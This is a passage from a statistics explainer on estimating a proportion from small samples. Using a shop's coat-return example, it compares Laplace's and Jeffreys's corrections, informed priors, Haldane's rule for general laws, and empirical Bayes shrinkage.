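No estimate, including the corrections in the table, is better than the sample proportion at every rate. Statisticians call an estimate *inadmissible* if another estimate's error is smaller at some rates and never larger, and *admissible* otherwise. For example, an estimate from only the first of three buyers is inadmissible, because using all three gives a smaller error at every rate except 0% and 100%, where both methods are exactly right. The sample proportion is admissible under squared error.

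The proof uses Haldane's prior as a set of weights. We multiply the mean squared error at each rate by 1/(p(1 − p)) and add up the results over all rates. For the sample proportion the product is always 1/n, so the total is also 1/n. Now consider a rival estimate. If it gives anything other than 0% after no successes, its total is infinite, because the weights near zero have an infinite area and the rival's error there doesn't vanish. For the same reason, it has to give 100% when all cases are successes. For any count in between, the weighted error is smallest at the mean of the curve

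$$p^{\,x-1}(1-p)^{\,n-x-1}$$

and this mean is x/n. Every estimate that differs from the sample proportion therefore has a larger total, so its error must be larger at some rate.

However, admissibility is a weak recommendation. The estimate that ignores the buyers and always answers 50% is also admissible, because it has no error if the true rate is 50%. The estimates with positive c are admissible too, since each is the posterior mean for a genuine prior. The dissertation *Bayes-suggested solutions in binomial estimation* (1971) uses this fact to find good candidates. It "temporarily" adopts a Bayesian viewpoint and treats the estimates from symmetric beta priors as a class of admissible estimators.

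Choosing among admissible estimates always involves a view about which rates matter most. A shop that thinks very high and very low return rates are common should use a small c, and one that expects rates near 50% should use a larger c.

### Logarithmic penalties

The sample proportion is no longer a good choice under the logarithmic score, because its penalty can be infinite. The main remaining choices are c = 1/2 and c = 1.

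We can compare the forecasts over a whole series of buyers. Before the first sale, both rules give a 50% chance of a return. If all three buyers return the coat, the probability that each rule gave to the whole series is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac56=0.3125 \quad\text{with } c=\tfrac12$$

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34=0.25 \quad\text{with } c=1$$

The total penalties, which are the negative logarithms of these numbers, are 1.16 and 1.39. For two returns and one kept coat, the probabilities are 0.0625 and 0.083, so adding one now has the smaller penalty.

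A fair comparison should also allow for how predictable the series was. The *regret* of a forecaster is the total penalty minus the penalty of the fixed rate that, in hindsight, fits the series best. These are the regrets for four series, calculated from formulas given by Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*:

| Series | Regret with c = 1/2 | Regret with c = 1 |
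|---|---|---|
| 3 returns from 3 buyers | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| 2 returns from 3 buyers | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 100 returns from 100 buyers | 2.88 | 4.62 |
| 50 returns from 100 buyers | 2.53 | 2.08 |

Adding a half is better than adding one for one-sided series, but worse for mixed ones. In long series, adding one has the smaller regret if the proportion of returns is between about 11% and 89%. The flat prior (adding one) and Jeffreys's prior (adding a half) have the same height at these limits, so each rule does better where its prior gives more weight.

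Adding a half is better in the worst case. Bhatt and Kim report that its largest average regret grows like half the logarithm of the number of cases, the slowest growth any forecaster can achieve, while the bound for Laplace's rule grows like the whole logarithm. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) states more simply that the error of the estimator with c = 1/2 is half of Laplace's. That describes the guarantees for long series but doesn't hold at every rate, since Laplace's rule had the smaller regret when 50 of 100 buyers returned the coat.

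The worst case matters in data compression, the field in which the Soviet mathematicians Rafail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov recommended adding a half. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable series and long ones to improbable series, as Jääsaari (2017) explains in *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources*. The length of the description in bits is the logarithmic penalty calculated with base 2. If a computer stores the record of 100 buyers who all returned the coat, the description is about 4.1 bits longer with c = 1/2, and 6.7 bits longer with c = 1, than it would be if the rate were known in advance.

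Adding a half is not quite the best rule for the worst case. If we use the best-fitting rate for each of the eight possible series of three buyers, their probabilities add up to 2.89. A forecaster's probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one series must get no more than 1/2.89 of its best-fitting probability. The forecaster's largest regret is therefore at least ln 2.89, or 1.06. With c = 1/2, it is 1.16. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) finds that such gaps close very slowly as a percentage of the regret, and warns that adding a half is near-optimal in the worst case only for very long series.

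The best amount to add also depends on how many outcomes are possible. Jääsaari proves that when the possible outcomes greatly outnumber the observations, adding 1/3 to each outcome's count gives the smallest worst-case regret of any constant.

The shop may care only about the fourth buyer. In that case, the relevant quantity is the expected penalty for one forecast, minus the penalty of someone who knew the true rate. *How to Achieve Minimax Expected Kullback-Leibler Distance from an Unknown Finite Distribution* shows that for Laplace's rule with two outcomes, the largest value of this excess is exactly

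$$\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

For three buyers, the largest excess is 0.22 with c = 1, which occurs when every buyer returns the coat or none does, and 0.13 with c = 1/2. At a true rate of 50%, however, the excess is 0.07 with c = 1 and 0.13 with c = 1/2, so here too the choice depends on the rates the shop expects. Krichevskiy (1998) found in *Laplace´s law of succession and universal encoding* that for a single forecast after a long series, the best addition in the worst case is about 0.509. Using this instead of 1/2 would change the estimate for the coat from 87.5% to 87.3%.

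These guarantees are all about averages. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) also covers guarantees that the excess penalty is small with a required level of confidence, such as 99%. Laplace's estimate is the best possible among rules that ignore the confidence level. Choosing the number of imaginary observations according to that level can give a stronger guarantee.

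### A comparison using real completion rates

The calculations so far show that the best correction depends on which true rates are common. Lewis and Sauro investigated this for usability tests with 5, 10, 15 and 20 participants, comparing the sample proportion with the Jeffreys, Laplace and Wilson estimates. They also included their own method, which changes the sample proportion only when everyone succeeds or everyone fails. If five out of five people complete a task, this method takes the midpoint between 4/5 and 5/5, which is 90%.

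They used three sets of true completion rates:

- 101 evenly spaced rates from 0% to 100%
- 51 evenly spaced rates from 50% to 100%
- the rates for 59 tasks from tests of financial software, which ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 79%

They calculated an estimate's error for every combination of true rate and number of successes. For example, if the true rate is 90% and all five participants succeed, the sample proportion is 10 points too high and Laplace's estimate is 4 points too low. They squared each error, weighted it by the probability of that number of successes at that rate, averaged the results and took the square root.

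With the 101 rates, Laplace's estimate had the smallest error for every sample size and number of successes. When none of five participants succeeded, its error was 33% below that of the sample proportion. Laplace's estimate was practically certain to do best here, because evenly spaced rates are almost the same as a flat prior, under which it minimises the average squared error for each number of successes. This part of the study therefore confirms the calculations but provides no evidence about real tasks.

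For rates from 50% to 100%, the most accurate estimate depended on how many participants succeeded. When fewer than half did, Wilson's estimate was best, because the sample proportion was certainly too low and Wilson's method raised it the most. When between 50% and about 75% succeeded, the sample proportion was usually best. For example, if three of five people complete a task and all rates above 50% are equally common, the best estimate is 67%. The sample proportion is 60%, and Laplace's rule moves it the wrong way, to 57%. When everyone succeeded, Laplace's estimate was best for all four sample sizes.

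The 59 real tasks provide the most useful comparison. For tests with five participants, the next table shows how much larger or smaller the error was than the sample proportion's.

| Number who succeeded | Jeffreys | Laplace | Wilson | Changing only 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22% | −36% | −43% | −26% |
| 1 | −14% | −23% | −32% | 0% |
| 2 | −4% | −8% | −11% | 0% |
| 3 | +5% | +9% | +14% | 0% |
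| 4 | +13% | +31% | +58% | 0% |
| 5 | −36% | −32% | −18% | −38% |

When four of five people succeeded, the sample proportion was 80%, very close to the average completion rate of 79% for real tasks. All three estimates with positive c moved it towards 50% and made it less accurate. When all five succeeded, the sample proportion of 100% was too high for most tasks, and every correction helped. The corrections also helped when two or fewer people succeeded, although such results are uncommon with that average.

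Larger samples gave a similar pattern. For the same 59 tasks, Laplace's estimate had a 21% larger error than the sample proportion after 8 successes in 10 and a 12% larger error after 17 in 20. Its error was 37% smaller after 10 successes in 10, and 31% smaller after 20 in 20. When everyone succeeded in the tests with 10, 15 and 20 people, Laplace's estimate was the most accurate of the five.

Lewis and Sauro recommend Laplace's estimate for tests where completion rates vary widely. If they usually lie between 50% and 100%, the advice depends on the result:

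- at or below 50%, use Wilson's estimate
- between 50% and 90%, keep the sample proportion
- from 90% to just below 100%, use the Laplace or Jeffreys estimate
- at 100%, use Laplace's estimate

They also advise testers to always adjust the estimate when there are fewer than 20 participants, which is hard to reconcile with using the unadjusted sample proportion in the middle range.

The 59 tasks all came from one kind of software, so another product could have a different pattern. Testers also tend to repair or drop hopeless tasks before the main test, which helps explain the high average. The recommendations amount to a rough way of moving estimates towards the rates that testers usually see, since they raise low results, leave results near 80% alone and lower perfect ones. A prior centred near 80% would do this with a single formula.

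### An estimate without a prior

Martin and colleagues object to choosing any default prior. They point out that Jeffreys's prior and the flat prior are both supposed to represent ignorance but give different answers from the same data. They see no compelling reason to prefer either, and argue that someone without prior information shouldn't proceed by "manufacturing artificial knowledge".

Their alternative limits how believable each rate can be and then minimises the worst-case expected squared error. After three returns, the limit is 6% for a return rate of 40%, 25% for 50%, 62% for 80% and 100% from about 87% upwards. Rates of 50% or less can therefore have a combined probability of at most 25%.

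For three returns from three buyers, this gives about 83%, between Laplace's 80% and Jeffreys's 87.5%. Martin and colleagues compare the three estimates for unanimous samples of 1 to 30 cases. Theirs equals Laplace's for a sample of two cases and lies between the other two for every other sample size. They acknowledge that the differences are small and base their argument on the method's foundations. Their method never reaches certainty after a unanimous sample, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a prior. It also guarantees that, whatever the true rate is, someone who rejects all rates with a limit of 5% or less will reject the true one at most 5% of the time.

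A Bayesian can reply that a default prior is an assumption, not necessarily a claim to knowledge. Readers who know that the shop used c = 1 can see what it assumed and repeat the calculation with another value. The possibilistic method also depends on choices. Martin and colleagues chose to measure loss by squared error and to minimise the worst case, and they allow other ways of ranking how well samples fit. Different choices could change the estimate, as different priors do.

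Another Bayesian objection concerns consistency from one sale to the next. Suppose the first buyer returns the coat. The possibilistic method gives the second buyer a 69.1% chance of returning it. If that happens, it gives the third buyer a 75% chance of doing the same. If the second buyer keeps the coat, the third buyer's chance of returning it is 50%. The two possible orders for one return and one kept coat then have different probabilities:

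| Next two buyers | Possibilistic method | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Return, then keep | 0.691 × 0.25 = 17.3% | 2/3 × 1/4 = 16.7% |
| Keep, then return | 0.309 × 0.50 = 15.5% | 1/3 × 1/2 = 16.7% |

The binomial model implies that the order of the outcomes makes no difference, and forecasts based on any single prior are consistent with this. A shop that used the possibilistic estimates to forecast one sale after another would treat the order as informative, which contradicts its own model. This is a serious objection if the shop wants a consistent set of forecasts, but it matters less if the shop wants one estimate and a guarantee about how often the method excludes the true rate.

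Both sides are arguing about what to do without prior information, and Martin and colleagues concede that assuming none at all is "quite unrealistic". A shop that has sold other coats knows something about how often customers return them. If customers had returned about one in ten, replacing the central value of 50% with 10% would change the shop's estimate more than moving from c = 1/2 to c = 1.

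## Putting background knowledge into the estimate

Suppose the shop's records show that customers returned about 20% of its comparable coats. Laplace's rule would still give the fourth buyer of the new coat an 80% chance of returning it, because the rule doesn't use these records and treats all return rates as equally probable before the first sale.

This flat prior is a definite claim about the coat, though people sometimes defend it as the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. It implies an 80% chance that the return rate is above 20%, and a 10% chance that it is above 90%. If the shop plans to sell 100 coats, the flat prior makes 0, 50 and 100 returns equally probable, which anyone who had sold clothes for a year would dispute.

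### How the description changes the answer

The flat prior also depends on how the shop describes the coat. Another shop might treat all values of p², the chance that two buyers both return the coat, as equally probable. For this shop, the chance that p is below 50% is the chance that p² is below 25%, which is 25%. Its prior density for p is 2p. Multiplying this by the likelihood p³ gives a posterior proportional to p⁴, which has a mean of 5/6. After three returns from three buyers, this shop would estimate an 83% chance that the fourth buyer returns the coat.

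The estimate also depends on the number of possible outcomes. When the shop treated keeping, refunds and exchanges as equally likely at the start, the estimate after three returns was only 4/6, or 67%, because this in effect adds three imaginary buyers, only one of whom wanted a refund.

| What the shop treats as equally probable | First buyer returns the coat | Next buyer, after 3 of 3 | Next buyer, after 0 of 3 | Next buyer, after 30 of 30 |
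|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values of p | 50% | 80% | 20% | 97% |
| All values of p² | 67% | 83% | 33% | 97% |
| All mixtures of three outcomes | 33% | 67% | 17% | 94% |

After 30 returns from 30 buyers, the shops' estimates are within about three percentage points of each other. After three returns, they differ by up to 17 points, even though these shops all know the same things about coats.

### The principle of indifference and its critics

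The usual argument for a flat prior is the *principle of indifference*, under which we give several alternatives equal probabilities if we know no reason to favour any of them. The English economist John Maynard Keynes coined the name in 1921, but the idea is much older. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) reports that Keynes traced it to Jakob Bernoulli, and that Hacking found it in a 1678 paper on games by Leibniz.

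Keynes showed that the principle of indifference easily leads to contradictions. If we know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, it seems as likely to be red as not, so red has a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to green, to yellow and to blue, and the four probabilities add up to 2. In another of his examples, a liquid's volume per unit of mass is somewhere between 1 and 3. If we treat all volumes in this range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the volume is below 2. The density is 1 divided by this volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. If we instead treat all densities in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the density is above 2/3. But a density above 2/3 means a volume below 1.5, so both answers can be right only if the volume has no chance of lying between 1.5 and 2.

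Keynes tried to save the principle by restricting it to a finite number of alternatives that cannot be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. This solves the problem of the book, since "not red" can be divided into other colours. But it also rules out a flat prior for the coat, because any band of return rates can be divided into two narrower bands. Keynes suggested cutting a continuous line into a finite number of segments and treating those as equally probable, but Psillos and Stergiou point out that nothing determines how many segments there should be.

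The same difficulty arises in finite populations. Suppose the manufacturer made only five coats. "Three returns" covers ten different sequences of results, while "five returns" covers only one, so the indivisible alternatives seem to be the 32 possible sequences. If these are equally probable, the shop can never learn anything about later buyers from earlier ones. After the first three buyers return their coats, four sequences remain, and the fourth buyer returns the coat in two of them, so the chance is still 50%. According to Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (2001), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap agonised over whether to give equal probabilities to individual sequences like these or to the proportions. The rule of succession requires equal probabilities for the proportions, but indifference alone gives no reason to prefer them.

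Keynes also argued that the rule contradicts itself, because it assumes that the probability of a return is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, yet puts the probability that the first buyer makes a return at exactly 1/2. This objection is weaker, because the return rate and the forecast for one buyer are different quantities. If a bag is equally likely to have 20% or 80% red balls, the first ball drawn has a 50% chance of being red, even though neither rate is 50%.

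Zabell singles out two earlier critics, the English logician George Boole in 1854 and the German physiologist Johannes von Kries in 1886. Boole noted that the rule applies only if observing an event is enough like drawing balls from an urn. Von Kries relied on a stricter condition, the *principle of cogent reason*, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if we have knowledge that bears equally on each. A carefully made die meets this condition because its shape is a positive reason to treat the six faces alike. The shop has no comparable reason to treat return rates of 10% and 90% as equally probable.

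Defenders of indifference often replied that the critics' examples involved some knowledge, and that the principle was meant for complete ignorance. Zabell considers this reply fatally flawed because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. The English logician W. S. Jevons proposed an exception, "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", which uses a meaningless adjective. Keynes answered that we still know a good deal about coefficients and about being positive, and asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of 1/2 for people who know no Arabic.

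The philosopher John Norton makes a more general objection, that no rule of induction is valid for every subject. An inference from past cases is good only if some fact about those particular cases supports it. The rule of succession is exactly right for a coin picked at random from an urn in which every possible bias is equally common, because the contents of the urn justify the flat prior. Few real problems are like this. One of Norton's examples is the chance of waking up tomorrow:

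| Person | Mornings so far | Chance of not waking tomorrow, by the rule | Chance implied by American mortality tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | about 7,300 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 311,000 |
| Woman aged 100 | about 36,500 | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rule of succession puts the woman's risk at a fifth of the man's because her record is longer, but her actual risk is about 300 times his. Norton would give no estimate if we had no background facts about the subject, however many successes we had seen.

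Franklin accepts that different descriptions can suggest different priors, but denies that this makes all priors equally good. Even if p and p² are both reasonable scales, that doesn't make p¹⁰⁰ one. A shop that treated all values of p¹⁰⁰ as equally probable would estimate a 96% chance that the fourth buyer will return the coat, even after the first three buyers kept theirs. We can reject that prior without knowing which prior is best.

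Franklin also argues that a prior with little information behind it should change quickly in response to new evidence. A coin that merely looks symmetrical has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that has landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 tosses. Ten heads in a row should change our estimate for the first coin much more. Keynes called this a difference in the *weight* of the evidence. Franklin adds that in real cases, people who disagree about a prior usually have different background information, which they can compare. Franklin and Norton would both advise a shop to look for facts about coats.

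People sometimes have to decide before better evidence arrives. Franklin cites a discussion in the Talmud about a mother whose first two sons died after circumcision. One rabbi ruled that she must not circumcise a third son, while another, Shimon ben Gamaliel, allowed the third but not a fourth. In a related case, three sisters had each lost a son in this way, and ben Gamaliel told a fourth sister not to circumcise hers. Counting the sisters' sons together makes sense only if the cause runs in families, and that background knowledge made a very small sample relevant to the fourth sister's decision.

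### Choosing a central rate and a prior strength

The shop can put what it knows into the estimate by choosing two numbers. The *central rate*, r, is its estimate of the return rate before the first sale. The *prior strength*, m, is the number of imaginary buyers that this estimate is worth. After x returns from n buyers, the new estimate is

$$\frac{x + m\,r}{n + m}$$

With a central rate of 20% and a strength of 10, the shop adds ten imaginary buyers to its data, two who returned the coat and eight who kept it. After three returns from three real buyers, the estimated chance that the fourth will return the coat is (3 + 2)/(3 + 10) = 5/13, or 38%. If all three had kept it, the estimate would be 2/13, or 15%.

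The formula comes from a beta prior with parameters mr and m(1 − r), by the same steps as Laplace's rule, which is the special case with r = 50% and m = 2. The estimate is again a weighted average of the sample proportion and the central rate. With m = 10 and three buyers, the sample proportion has a weight of 3/13, or 23%, and the central rate has the other 77%.

To choose the central rate, the shop has to decide which earlier products are comparable. Coats with the same sizing and a similar price are probably a better guide than all clothes, but if there are only two such coats, their record may also be a small sample. A shop with records for many products can estimate both r and m from them. Otherwise, it has to rely on judgement.

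Few people have a direct feeling for m, but a manager can usually say how much a few cases would change their mind. Suppose that k returns in a row would raise the manager's estimate from r to q. Solving the formula for m gives

$$m = \frac{k(1-q)}{q-r}$$

If three returns would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%, m is 3 × 0.5/0.3 = 5. If they would raise it only to 30%, m is 21. It is best to ask before the results come in, because a manager who has already seen three returns might choose m to get a convenient answer.

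The manager can also check m against the shop's earlier coats. Setting r = 20% and m = 10 implies only a 2% chance that more than half of all buyers would return a given coat. If one in ten earlier coats had a return rate that high, m = 10 is too large.

An informed prior also keeps the estimate from depending on how many outcomes the shop distinguishes. Suppose the shop expects two out of ten buyers to want a refund, one to want an exchange and seven to keep the coat, and uses these as its imaginary buyers. After three refunds, the chance that the fourth buyer wants one is 5/13, or about 38%. The answer is the same if the shop combines exchanges with kept coats, because there are still two imaginary refunds among ten imaginary buyers. The flat priors gave 67% with three categories and 80% with two because they assigned one imaginary buyer to each category, so combining two categories removed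 an imaginary buyer.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a theorem of W. E. Johnson's that supports this kind of formula without first assuming a beta prior. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, the order of the buyers doesn't matter, every sequence is possible, and the probability of each outcome depends only on its own count and the number of buyers so far. Then either the shop learns nothing from its buyers, or it must estimate the probability of each outcome by adding a fixed number of imaginary cases to the real ones. The theorem doesn't determine how many imaginary cases to add.

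The choices of r and m depend partly on judgement, so the shop should try several values. The table shows the estimate after three returns from three buyers.

| Prior strength | Central rate 10% | Central rate 20% | Central rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| m = 5 | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| m = 10 | 31% | 38% | 46% |
| m = 20 | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| m = 50 | 15% | 25% | 34% |

The estimates range from 15% to 72%, so background knowledge matters a great deal here, but the shop may not need an exact figure. Suppose it would stop selling the coat if the chance of another return were above 50%. With a central rate of 20%, the chance is that high only if m is below 5. The manager then only has to decide whether the old records should count for fewer than five buyers. If that is hard to say, three returns aren't enough to settle the question, and it may be worth selling a few more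 coats before deciding.

### The sunrise calculation

Background knowledge can also raise an estimate above the one from Laplace's rule. The standard example is the sunrise, which philosophers discussed before Laplace did. In 1739, David Hume wrote that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Richard Price disagreed and used the example in the appendix to Bayes's essay.

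Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world who sees the sun, loses it at night and then sees it return. After that one return, Price gave odds of 3 to 1 that the sun was more likely than not to return again. As in Price's other examples, these are odds that the rate is above one half. After a million returns, they would be about 2^1,000,000 to 1, a number with more than 300,000 digits, while the rule of succession would put the odds of another sunrise at only 1,000,001 to 1. Price calculated that the rate itself would still be uncertain, with a roughly even chance that the true odds of a return were above 1.4 million to 1. Price concluded that no number of sunrises could prove that the sun would always rise.

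Taking history to have begun 5,000 years earlier, Laplace counted 1,826,213 days and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Counting in years would have given only 5,001 to 1. Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it", but writers who mock the calculation often leave this out. As Zabell explains, Laplace was calculating only the probability that comes from repetition. Price had similarly warned that the method assumes total ignorance of nature.

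Someone who knows why the sun rises wouldn't treat sunrises as independent cases, because they all depend on the Earth continuing to turn. A catastrophe that stopped the Earth from turning would prevent every later sunrise. To estimate that risk, an astronomer would look for objects large enough to do this, since we would learn little about them from a longer list of past sunrises.

Augustus De Morgan described the probabilities from Laplace's rule as "merely minima", which other knowledge could increase. Other knowledge does increase the probability that the sun will rise, but it can also lower an estimate. The shop lowered its estimate from 80% to 38% by using what it knew about comparable coats.

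### How far a unanimous record reaches

Prevost and Lhuilier's formula for several further draws also holds under a flat prior. After n cases that all agree, the chance that the next z cases agree too is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+z+1}$$

This comes from applying the rule to each case in turn. The chance of three more returns of the coat is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 4/7, or 57%.

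The chance falls quickly as z grows. De Morgan gave the example of 100 cases that have all agreed, with 1,000 still to examine. The chance that all the remaining cases agree is about 9% (odds of 1,000 to 101 against). He admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but thought the calculation was right and that our expectations come partly from other knowledge, especially the belief that nature follows uniform laws.

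We can be 90% sure that all the new cases will agree only if there are at most about one ninth as many of them as there are in the existing record. For n + 1 new cases, the chance is exactly 1/2. After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, there would therefore be an even chance that the sun would fail to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years. Harold Jeffreys objected that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

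For an unlimited number of new cases, the chance falls to zero. A flat prior therefore gives zero probability to a *universal law*, a statement that every case without exception has some feature. This also follows from the prior itself, because the single point p = 100% has no width and so has zero probability, which no later evidence can change. The same is true of every beta prior, including the informed ones in the previous table.

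This is harmless for return rates, since nobody expects every future buyer to return a coat, but it is less acceptable in science and mathematics. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Computers have confirmed it for about two billion billion even numbers in a row. With a flat prior, the probability that it holds for all even numbers is still zero. Franklin thinks a prior that rules out all laws in advance is wrong.

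### Haldane's rule

The remedy is to assign the general law its own probability before looking at any cases. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys argued for this in 1921, after Broad had shown how little support the rule of succession gives to general laws. In 1932, J. B. S. Haldane worked out what this approach implies for the next case, using a prior other than the one now named after him.

Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that a law holds and every case agrees. If it doesn't hold, all rates are equally probable. The law makes n agreeing cases certain, while the flat prior gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the sample is n + 1 times as probable under the law. Since the two possibilities began with equal probabilities, the law now has a probability of

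$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same expression as Laplace's rule, but here it is the probability that all cases agree, however many there are. The next case can be an exception only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/(n + 2). If it is false, Laplace's rule applies, and the chance of an exception is again 1/(n + 2). Multiplying these gives the chance of an exception, so the chance that the next case agrees is

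$$1-\frac{1}{(n+2)^2}$$

After ten cases that all agree, this is 143/144, or 99.3%, compared with 91.7% under Laplace's rule.

The difference is greater for a series of new cases. After 10 out of 10, the law has a probability of 11/12. If it is false, there is a 1/2 chance that the next 11 cases will agree anyway. The total chance that they all agree is

$$\frac{11}{12}\times 1+\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{23}{24}$$

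or 96%, instead of Laplace's 50%. In De Morgan's example, the chance that all 1,000 remaining cases agree rises from 9% to 99%.

| Cases so far, all agreeing | Probability of the law | Next case agrees: Laplace | Next case agrees: Haldane | Next n + 1 cases all agree: Laplace | Next n + 1 cases all agree: Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.3% | 50% | 95.8% |
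| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 50% | 99.5% |

These results depend on the prior probability of the law. If it is w, the chance that the next case is an exception is

$$\frac{1-w}{(n+2)(nw+1)}$$

Haldane's paper has 1 instead of 1 − w in the numerator. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this must be a mistake, since an exception should be impossible when w = 1. With w = 1%, ten agreeing cases raise the probability of the law to only 10%, and the next case has a 92.5% chance of agreeing, hardly more than under Laplace's rule.

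Choosing the law "always" may also seem suspicious, since "never" was just as possible before the first case. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore consider a version that gives each of these laws a probability of 1/4 and leaves 1/2 for the flat prior. The first case eliminates one of the laws. After ten agreeing cases, the chance that the next one agrees is 98.7%, slightly less than with Haldane's prior.

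A single exception disproves the law. If the eleventh case differs from the first ten, only the flat prior remains. The chance that the twelfth case agrees with the majority is then 11/13, or about 85%.

### When a law deserves its own probability

Haldane's prior is reasonable when experience with similar questions shows that regularities without exceptions are common. If ten pure samples of a new chemical compound melt at the same temperature, a chemist will expect the eleventh to do the same, because other pure compounds have fixed melting points. Price likewise argued in 1763 that once we know nature is generally regular, one or a few experiments can justify a much stronger expectation. Wagenmakers and colleagues find an even earlier version in the second-century Greek physician Galen. He reasoned that after one trial of a medicine, we can't tell whether its effect occurs always, usually,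 half the time or rarely. We need further trials to find out, and "always" remains possible until the first exception.

Even when a law is plausible, counting the cases that fit it can be misleading. Franklin's example is the statement that all humans are less than 5 metres tall. Everyone we have met fits it. If an expedition found a person 4.99 metres tall, that person would fit it too, but the discovery would show that the statement is almost certainly false, because heights vary continuously and someone slightly taller would probably exist. The formulas can't account for this because they treat every case that fits the law alike.

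Haldane's prior is a poor choice for the coat because the shop has no reason, before the first sale, to give a probability of 1/2 to a return rate of exactly 100%. Buyers differ in size and taste, and some will keep even a badly made coat because it suits them or because they never get round to returning it. After three returns, the prior would give an 80% chance that every future buyer returns the coat, and a 96% chance that the fourth buyer does.

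The idea of giving a special possibility its own probability can still help. Suppose the shop knows that 5% of new coats have a serious fault, such as a zip that breaks, and that 90% of buyers return a faulty coat. For the other 95%, it uses the prior with a central rate of 20% and a strength of 10. Three returns from three buyers have a probability of 0.73 if the coat has the fault, but only 0.018 if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault rises from 5% to 68%, and the chance of a fourth return is

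$$0.68\times 0.90+0.32\times 0.38\approx 0.73$$

This is almost twice the 38% that the shop gets if it ignores the possibility of a fault. If only 1% of new coats have such a fault, the chance of a fourth return is 53%. The shop can learn more by inspecting the three returned coats. Three broken zips would point to a fault, while three coats in good condition that didn't fit would make a fault much less likely.

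## Shrinking many small samples toward their common rate

A shop with records for many products can estimate the central rate and the prior strength instead of guessing them. Suppose it has sold twelve earlier coat styles to ten buyers each, and the numbers of returns were 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Then 24 of the 120 buyers, or 20%, returned their coats.

The shop could use each coat's own sample proportion, which would give rates from 0% to 60%. It could also give all twelve coats a rate of 20%, which assumes that the sample proportions differ only by luck. The true rates probably differ, but by less than the sample proportions do, because the coats share the same customers and returns policy but differ in cut and quality. How far to move each estimate towards 20% depends on how much the true rates differ, and the counts provide some evidence about that.

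### The beta-binomial model

In the *beta-binomial model*, each coat has its own return rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean r and strength m. Each buyer of that coat then returns it with that probability, independently of the others. The beta distribution is the informed prior from the previous section, except that it now describes how rates vary across a real collection of coats.

The variance of the true rates is

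$$V=\frac{r(1-r)}{m+1}$$

so a large m means that the coats are similar. If the common rate is 20%, the standard deviation of the true rates is 28 percentage points with m = 1, 12 points with m = 10 and 4 points with m = 100.

Averaging the binomial formula over the beta distribution gives the probability of x returns from n buyers:

$$P(x)=\binom{n}{x}\frac{B\big(x+mr,\;n-x+m(1-r)\big)}{B\big(mr,\;m(1-r)\big)}$$

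Here B(a, b) is the area under the curve p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1. With r = 20% and m = 10, a coat with ten buyers has a 21% chance of no returns and a 4% chance of six or more. If every coat had a true rate of exactly 20%, these chances would be 11% and 0.6%. Differences between coats therefore make extreme counts more common than luck alone would, and the shop can detect the differences from this excess.

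Estimating r and m from the groups and then using them as a prior is called *empirical Bayes*. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) credits the name to Herbert Robbins, who developed the theory in the 1950s. The statistician Corrado Gini had solved a version for proportions in 1911 while studying the sex ratio at birth. Insurers have used similar methods since 1918 to set premiums for groups with short claims records.

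### Estimating the prior strength from the counts

The first step is to estimate the common rate as 24/120, or 20%. The next is to measure how much the twelve sample proportions vary. Their squared distances from 20% add up to 0.32, and dividing by 11 gives a variance of 0.0291, or a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Part of this variation is binomial noise. If every coat had a true rate of 20%, the noise would have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. It is slightly smaller when the rates differ, because the average of p(1 − p) across the coats is then r(1 − r) − V. Writing S² for the observed variance, we have

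$$S^2=V+\frac{r(1-r)-V}{n}$$

and solving for V gives

$$V=\frac{S^2-r(1-r)/n}{1-1/n}=\frac{0.0291-0.0160}{0.9}\approx 0.01455$$

The true rates therefore have an estimated standard deviation of 12 points. The prior strength follows from the formula for V:

$$m=\frac{r(1-r)}{V}-1=\frac{0.16}{0.01455}-1\approx 10$$

The last step is to add ten imaginary buyers to each coat, two of whom returned it.

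| Returns from ten buyers | Number of coats | Sample proportion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 40% |

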